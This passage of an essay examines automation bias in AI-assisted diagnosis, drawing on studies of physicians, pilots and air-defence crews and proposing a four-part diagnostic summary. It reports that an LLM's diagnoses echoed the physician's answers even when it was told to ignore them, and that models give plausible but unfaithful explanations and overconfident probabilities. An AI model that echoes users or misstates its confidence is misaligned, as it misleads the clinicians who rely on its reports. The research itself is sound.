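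His second criticism is that the policies let an agency introduce an algorithm it could not otherwise justify, by answering doubts about it with a promise that a person will review its output. The reviewer then takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching, and less of it falls on the agency and the vendor. In the emergency-department example, the order carried the doctor's name but did not mention the AI system.

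Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and the public could review and reject the plan before the system went into use. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this over the AI Act's approach. Democratic approval fits a government agency better than a private clinic, but a hospital could gather similar evidence by planting known errors in a trial of a new system and counting how many its own doctors caught.

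A human reviewer can be worth keeping even if unreliable. The AutoCAMS students and the nurses who judged an LLM's advice caught many errors that would otherwise have gone through. A reviewer may also have information that the machine lacks, like the nurse who could see the woman's pallor. And someone wrongly accused of fraud needs a person with the authority to correct the record. These reasons are compatible with Green's main point, because he objects to treating the reviewer as a reason to trust the machine and does not propose leaving it unsupervised.

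Whether a reviewer reduces errors also depends on how many correct diagnoses she rejects. Suppose a system makes 10,000 diagnoses and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer who rejects half of the wrong ones stops 250 errors. If she also rejects 5% of the 9,500 correct ones, she introduces 475 new errors. Assuming both kinds of error do equal harm, she must reject fewer than about 2.6% of the correct diagnoses to do more good than harm. The nurses rejected 16% of correct recommendations, but their system was wrong half of the time, which gave them good reason to be suspicious.

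A rejection does not have to be final, however. If the reviewer doubts the output and opens the scan or orders another test, most of the 475 patients lose some time but still receive the right treatment, and the 250 avoid the wrong one. Oversight rules that cover only overriding or reversing an output omit this more useful response.

### User, design and organisation

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a brief by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), attributes automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation. It illustrates each cause with a case from outside medicine.

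The brief uses Tesla's driver-assistance systems to discuss the user's role. These systems require drivers to keep watching the road, but some drivers overestimate the car's abilities and pay too little attention. To discuss design, the brief compares Airbus with Boeing. Airbus's flight computers normally refuse commands that would exceed safe limits, while Boeing has traditionally let pilots override such limits. Either approach can work if the pilots understand it. Boeing departed from its own approach with the 737 MAX, in which software could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The company had not described the software in the pilots' manuals, so pilots had authority over the aircraft but lacked the information they needed to use it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

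The third case compares two American air-defence systems. The army ran its Patriot missiles in a largely automatic mode, while the navy kept closer human control over its Aegis system. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

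Closer human control did not prevent errors with Aegis. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The navy's investigation found that the system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The crew failed to use a machine's correct output, unlike the Patriot operators, whose error would be called over-reliance in diagnosis.

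CSET's division also shows that a rule about the overseer can address only a small part of the problem. The emergency doctor did not know that the system performed badly on blurred scans (user), the summary left out the probability (design), and he was reading it between two other patients (organisation). Training him would have addressed only the first problem.

### Being answerable for accuracy or for speed

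An organisation also decides what its staff have to answer for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). In their study, 181 students did a computer task with gauges and a fallible aid like the one in Skitka's other experiments. Some were told they would have to justify their overall performance, and others only the accuracy of their responses, their speed or their steering. A comparison group had to justify nothing.

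Students held accountable for accuracy or overall performance checked the aid's directives more often and made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed did not have this effect. The finding is useful because the accountability instruction changed people's behavior without mentioning automation bias or altering the screen or the aid.

A similar instruction had no significant effect on the airline pilots in the 1998 study. Pilots are already answerable for their flights, so the experimenter's announcement may have added little. The same could be true of doctors, who know that a patient can complain or sue. But doctors are also answerable for speed. If a hospital counts how many summaries each doctor clears per hour and checks accuracy only after someone is hurt, speed becomes the more immediate concern.

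Accountability can also go too far. A doctor who expects blame for following a machine's error, but not for ignoring its correct advice, has a reason to reject good diagnoses or order needless tests. It would be fairer to review a sample of both kinds of case and check whether the doctor had looked at the evidence, whatever the outcome.

### Oversight compared with crew resource management

Crew resource management makes checking a routine part of someone's job, whereas oversight rules mostly describe what a person must be able to do.

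| | Crew resource management | Oversight rules |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | One pilot flies and the other monitors | The deployer names an overseer, who may also be the person using the output |
| Access to evidence | Both pilots can read the instruments | The AI Act requires an output that people can interpret, and the FDA recommends showing its basis |
| Time | Critical actions wait until the other pilot has checked | No minimum, though the FDA denies its exemption to time-critical software |
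| Authority | Either pilot can object, and the captain decides | The overseer can disregard, reverse or stop the system |
| Training | Regular practice in simulators | Competence and training required, but no set amount of practice |

The law is most specific about the authority to overrule, which clinicians are least likely to lack, and weakest on the time to review. A doctor who can overrule a diagnosis but has only 20 seconds to read it has about as much control as the staff at Michigan's agency whose only involvement was clicking a button.

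The difference in roles also matters. Checking is one of a monitoring pilot's main tasks during the flight, but under the AI Act a hospital can name the treating doctor as overseer. That doctor then has to treat patients quickly and also slow down to check the machine. Naming a second person would not solve this by itself, as Skitka's experiment with crews showed. The second person would need to look at the evidence before treatment starts, roughly as Article 14 already requires when a system identifies a face in a crowd.

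Hospitals could reserve that check for dangerous treatments, such as an anticoagulant for a patient nine days out of surgery. Neither European nor American rules prevent them from doing so now, without waiting for 2028.

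## What makes people check: training, order of work and the AI's own report

Hospitals don't have enough staff for a second person to check every diagnosis, so most of the checking falls to whoever receives it. Training is the usual way to improve this checking, and it sometimes works. In AutoCAMS, students who had seen the aid give one false diagnosis rarely accepted another. A lesson on the two types of error reduced commission errors among students, but not among pilots. The physicians in Qazi's trial had all taken a course on LLMs, yet they still did worse with flawed advice than with error-free advice. A doctor also has to remember the training months later, while other patients are waiting. Researchers have therefore tried changing what the doctor sees with the diagnosis and when she sees it.

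### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi's team then tested a possible remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint of June 2026, 72 physicians with AI training each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw the recommendations alone, while the treatment group also saw two cues.

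The first cue told physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test sets. The second was a rating of the recommendation in front of them, which appeared as a number and a traffic light. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's general accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's general accuracy were 85% (an invented figure), the colours would work like this:

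| Ratings by the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 80, 70 | 80 | Red |
| 95, 90, 85 | 90 | Orange |
| 100, 100, 100 | 100 | Green |

A green light requires complete confidence from all three models, so it should be rare. This is sensible in a device meant to prevent over-reliance, because a green light on a wrong diagnosis would give a doctor one more reason to accept it.

The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference on the three sound recommendations, the gain on the flawed ones was about 15 points, but the cues may also have raised the average by encouraging physicians to accept good advice. The team's first trial, in which flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points, used a different version of ChatGPT and a different group of physicians. The true gain from the cues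 could also be close to one point, so the results don't establish that the cues offset about half of that loss.

The trial cannot show which cue worked, because the treatment group saw both and the control group saw neither. The accuracy figure might have made physicians warier of all six recommendations, while the light would have drawn their attention to particular ones. A trial with four groups (no cue, the accuracy figure alone, the light alone, and both) could separate these effects. A fifth group with randomly coloured lights would show whether the ratings mattered or whether any light would have reminded physicians to think.

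The lights may also have been more accurate in the trial than they would be in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, so the rating models had a fair chance of detecting that the recommendation did not fit the case. When an LLM makes an error because a case is misleading, other LLMs may well rate the same wrong answer highly. One of the raters, GPT-5.1, was apparently also the model that had generated the advice, so its rating was not an independent check. In practice, some wrong diagnoses would get an orange light, and a doctor who had learned to look out for red might check those less carefully than she would with no light.

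An older experiment with pilots is more informative about case-by-case warnings. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own performance. These pilots had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

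In the rule for when to check, overall reliability gives a pilot the average p, and updated confidence gives the p for the current case. The result therefore suggests that the light in Qazi's trial is the more promising of the two cues. But a pilot who responds wrongly to ice can feel within moments that the aircraft is not recovering, while the doctor who ordered the anticoagulant might have had no such signal for hours.

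### Deciding before the AI answers

Another way to make people think for themselves is to withhold the AI's answer until they have given their own, a technique called cognitive forcing. The doctor can then compare her diagnosis with the AI's and has a reason to look again if they differ. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of conversations with LLMs, summarizes earlier research as suggesting that the technique may reduce over-reliance but require more effort.

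People may abandon a correct answer even after committing to it. Participants in the Swedish eardrum experiment recorded their own diagnoses first, but still gave up 54% of the correct ones when the suggestion was wrong. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. They changed their ratings for various reasons, including findings that they had overlooked and the AI had highlighted. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A doctor who decides first may therefore take the AI's agreement as reassurance without reopening the images.

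*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders of work directly. Seventy US physicians, nearly all internal medicine specialists, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. In the AI-second group, physicians wrote their answers using conventional references, pasted them into the system along with the case, and then kept or revised them. In the AI-first group, physicians saw the system's diagnoses and suggested next steps before they wrote anything. The system could then compare the physician's answers with its own and criticise each diagnosis.

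| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians before they saw the AI's answer | 75% | Not reported separately |
| AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | Not applicable |

The differences between the two orders in this table could be due to chance. The AI-first group did better by 8.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient.

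The trial did not test what happens when the AI is wrong, so this result may not be evidence against making doctors decide first. Its researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group. A physician who copied the AI's answers without reading the case would have scored about 87%, more than the physicians who thought for themselves. When an AI system is this accurate, physicians can over-rely on it heavily and still have a high average score.

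Having doctors answer before they see the AI's answer at least makes the harm visible, because it leaves a record of what they first thought. Scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's answer, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12, mostly by one point out of four. A hospital that recorded first answers could count the correct diagnoses its doctors abandoned.

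Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors' answers influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases. This influence sometimes persisted even when the model was instructed to disregard the physician's answers. When this happens, the AI's agreement is not independent verification, as in the Spanish consultations. The obvious solution is for the software to give the AI only the case, store its answer, and show it to the doctor after she has committed to her own.

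Deciding before seeing the AI's diagnosis takes longer. After Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the AI-second group took 92 seconds longer per case than the AI-first group. That would add about an hour to a shift in which a doctor receives 40 AI diagnoses. An emergency department would struggle to spend this extra time on every patient, but it could ask doctors to decide first when a treatment is dangerous, or in a random sample of cases to find out how they respond to AI errors.

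### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

An explanation can make a wrong diagnosis easier to reject or easier to believe, depending largely on whether the reader can check it. A doctor can look up "Haemoglobin has fallen from 118 to 94" in seconds, whereas "The pattern is typical of a clot" sounds like a reason but gives her nothing to look up. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

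Making a check easier can also make it worthwhile. In the earlier example of a system with a 1% error rate, a check cost 20 and prevented an expected loss of only 9. If the summary displayed the relevant image next to the diagnosis and this reduced the cost to 5, the doctor would have a good reason to check, and no one would need to persuade her to distrust the system.

An explanation may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect the model's actual decision process. The LLM in the emergency-department example could have fluently explained why the dark patch was a clot without ever having seen the patch.

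References can increase people's trust in an AI's answer without making them check it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes research in which people tended to trust LLM output that had references, even when the sources were fabricated or irrelevant. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which answers with sources led to less over-reliance, although participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The experimenters had selected good sources, so the benefit may have come more from recognisable names than from anything people read. People might trust wrong answers just as much if a model attached equally respectable names to them.

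Warren and colleagues then tested what happens when the evidence is on the same screen. In their experiment, published in January 2026, 208 people recruited online each considered eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and was wrong about half of them. Participants decided whether to use its verdict or do more research. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and some saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could open two evidence documents with a click.

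| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The differences in the first two rows could be chance. People who received an explanation opened less of the evidence but were not clearly worse at rejecting wrong verdicts. Some used the explanation as a summary of the documents, and others saw faults in the AI's reasoning when they read it. The explanations therefore seem to have let people read less without measurable harm, at least when people could easily check them against the documents.

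In the study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues report that only 10% to 28% of people clicked in earlier studies that linked to outside pages. Putting the evidence next to the verdict is easy, and the result suggests that people will look at it. The setting was unusually favourable, though. Participants had up to five minutes per claim and nothing else to do, and they could choose "do more research" without having to do any. They turned down 27% of the correct verdicts, which in a hospital would mean many needless delays. People can also open a document without taking it in, as some of the AutoCAMS students showed.

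The certainty percentages affected people more than the explanations did. Participants used 63% of the verdicts that the AI gave with high certainty and 47% of those it gave with low certainty. But Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong just as often as low-certainty ones, which meant that the percentages in this experiment did not indicate whether the AI was right.

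### When an AI's expression of doubt helps

An AI's statement that it is unsure helps only if the AI is more likely to be wrong when it makes one. Suppose a system makes 1,000 diagnoses, adds "I am not sure" to 100 of them, and gets 50 of the 1,000 wrong. A doctor who checks the 100 hedged diagnoses might find 40 of the errors if the system is much more likely to hedge when it is wrong. If it hedges at random, she will find about five, and she may trust the other 900 diagnoses more than she should.

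*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows how much an AI's own report can affect whether people catch its mistakes. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person told an AI which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place, without seeing which one it chose. A new group of 210 people read the exchanges and judged whether the AI had picked the right piece. Those who saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong placements and could not tell right placements from wrong ones. Another group saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and, when the placement was wrong, also expressed doubt. They accepted only 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

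The researchers knew which placements were wrong, so they could attach these hedges to exactly those. When they used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to hedge, people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. The model's uncertainty was little better than chance at distinguishing wrong placements from right ones. Given one of each, the model would have been more uncertain about the wrong one only about 55% of the time.

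AI systems may also fail to report their own uncertainty. The three models that Poelitz and colleagues examined became more uncertain when instructions were vaguer, but GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after only 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7%. A model's raw probabilities can be misleading too. In one analysis they averaged 97% when the model was right only 53% of the time. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was gave more realistic figures. Participants in the human study judged recorded puzzle moves and could not ask the AI anything, so the percentages are weak evidence about doctors, but hedging on the points that are uncertain should matter in diagnosis too.

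More detailed displays of uncertainty are not necessarily better. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with an LLM's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could search the web or follow links before they answered. A comparison group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw one of three displays:

| Display of uncertainty | Effect compared with no display |
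|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | Less confidence in their own answers, no more agreement with the AI |
| A score for each step of the argument | The same, and less checking of outside sources |
| Shading on each word | More agreement with the AI |

The shading may have failed because it showed how predictable each word was, not whether the statement was true. A model can split its probability between two names for the correct condition, or give a high probability to the name of the wrong one. The result for the step-by-step scores is more worrying because it suggests that people relied on the AI to identify its own weak points instead of checking the rest.

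None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard, but they also balanced the questions for both correctness and level of uncertainty. If the wrong answers looked no more uncertain than the right ones, as that design implies, no display could have helped people tell them apart. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how displays change behaviour than of whether a display that showed more uncertainty for wrong answers would prevent errors.

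The wording of a hedge also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Poelitz and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which hedges made people accept fewer answers overall without improving their accuracy. These results are compatible, because people who become warier of every answer will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes from earlier experiments that some ways of expressing uncertainty help and others do not.

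The opposite worry is that people over-rely on an LLM more when it writes fluent, confident prose than when it gives only a verdict. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of it in the studies it reviewed.

### What developers ask of their models

The largest developers have published rules on how their models should express doubt. In the constitution it released in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated, which means acknowledging uncertainty or missing knowledge where relevant and conveying neither more nor less confidence than they have. Anthropic also wants Claude to volunteer information the user would want, and to be honest about what it did, what it did not do, and any mistakes it made.

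OpenAI's equivalent, the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, tells models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit about it when an error would have serious consequences. By default, models should use ordinary language and give numbers only if the user asks. OpenAI also wants them to be open about their sources and known errors in their work.

A model that followed either set of rules would not have written "Acute pulmonary embolism" based on a probability of 0.71. It should also have mentioned the fall in haemoglobin, if it had the result. But these documents state what the developers are aiming for, and their models may not be calibrated even if the developers sincerely intend them to be. The rules also cannot supply missing information. If an imaging system passes on only the words "pulmonary embolism, right lower lobe", the LLM cannot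 detect that the scan was blurred. The most it can honestly do is state that the diagnosis came from another system and that it did not have the images.

OpenAI's preference for ordinary language is reasonable in conversation but less suitable for a hospital. One doctor may read "probably" as 60% and another as 90%, and if the treatment is a dangerous drug, that difference could decide whether they repeat the scan. A hospital can instruct a model to report numbers, but it would first have to check whether diagnoses given a 71% probability are right about 71% of the time.

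### One diagnosis, reported in four parts

A summary could make checking easier by separating what the machines observed from what they inferred, and by stating what nobody had checked. It could also name a test that would show the diagnosis to be wrong. The emergency doctor read two lines: "Acute pulmonary embolism, right lower lobe. Raised D-dimer supports the diagnosis." In four parts, the same invented case might read:

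| Part | Text of the summary |
|---|---|
| Observed | The imaging system detected a dark patch in an artery of the right lower lung. Movement blurred the images of this area. D-dimer is raised. Haemoglobin is 94, down from 118 three days ago. |
| Inferred | The patch is probably a clot (0.71). The main alternative is blur from breathing. The D-dimer result adds little, because it also rises after surgery. |
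| Not checked | This summary's author is an LLM that has not seen the images. No radiologist has reported on them. The files do not explain the fall in haemoglobin, and nobody has ruled out bleeding. |
| What would refute it | A repeat scan without blur that shows the artery to be clear. Before giving an anticoagulant, examine the patient for bleeding and ask about black stools. |

The last part is probably the most useful to a busy doctor, because it replaces a vague duty to be careful with a question he can ask the patient in a few seconds. It also directs him to information that isn't in the AI's files. If the patient reports black stools, she could still have a clot, but she might also have a bleeding ulcer, and the usual treatment for the clot could then kill her.

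The format depends on the software as much as on the LLM. The imaging system has to pass on the blur and the probability, and the LLM needs the earlier blood results. The labels can also be wrong. An LLM that adds "due to worsening control" to a patient's record could also list an inference under "observed", where a reader would be less likely to question it. A model may also fail to identify what it hasn't checked, so an empty third row would not prove that someone had checked everything. Software could fill in part of that row more reliably by recording which files the model had received and whether anyone had opened the scan.

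Another drawback is that the new summary is about ten times as long as the old one. A hospital might show the four parts only when the probability is low, the treatment is dangerous or an unexplained result stands out. All three were true in this case.

None of the experiments described here tested this format as a whole, and the evidence on its parts is mixed. Precise descriptions and doubts raised in the right places helped people reject wrong puzzle moves, and most of Warren's participants read evidence that was one click away. But participants who saw a score for each step of an LLM's argument checked fewer outside sources than those who saw none. A doctor might likewise read the row headed "not checked", feel well informed, and order the anticoagulant without opening the scan. A trial of the format would therefore have to record what doctors looked at and asked about before they treated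 the patient. It would also have to include enough correct diagnoses to show whether the longer report delayed treatment for patients who did have clots.
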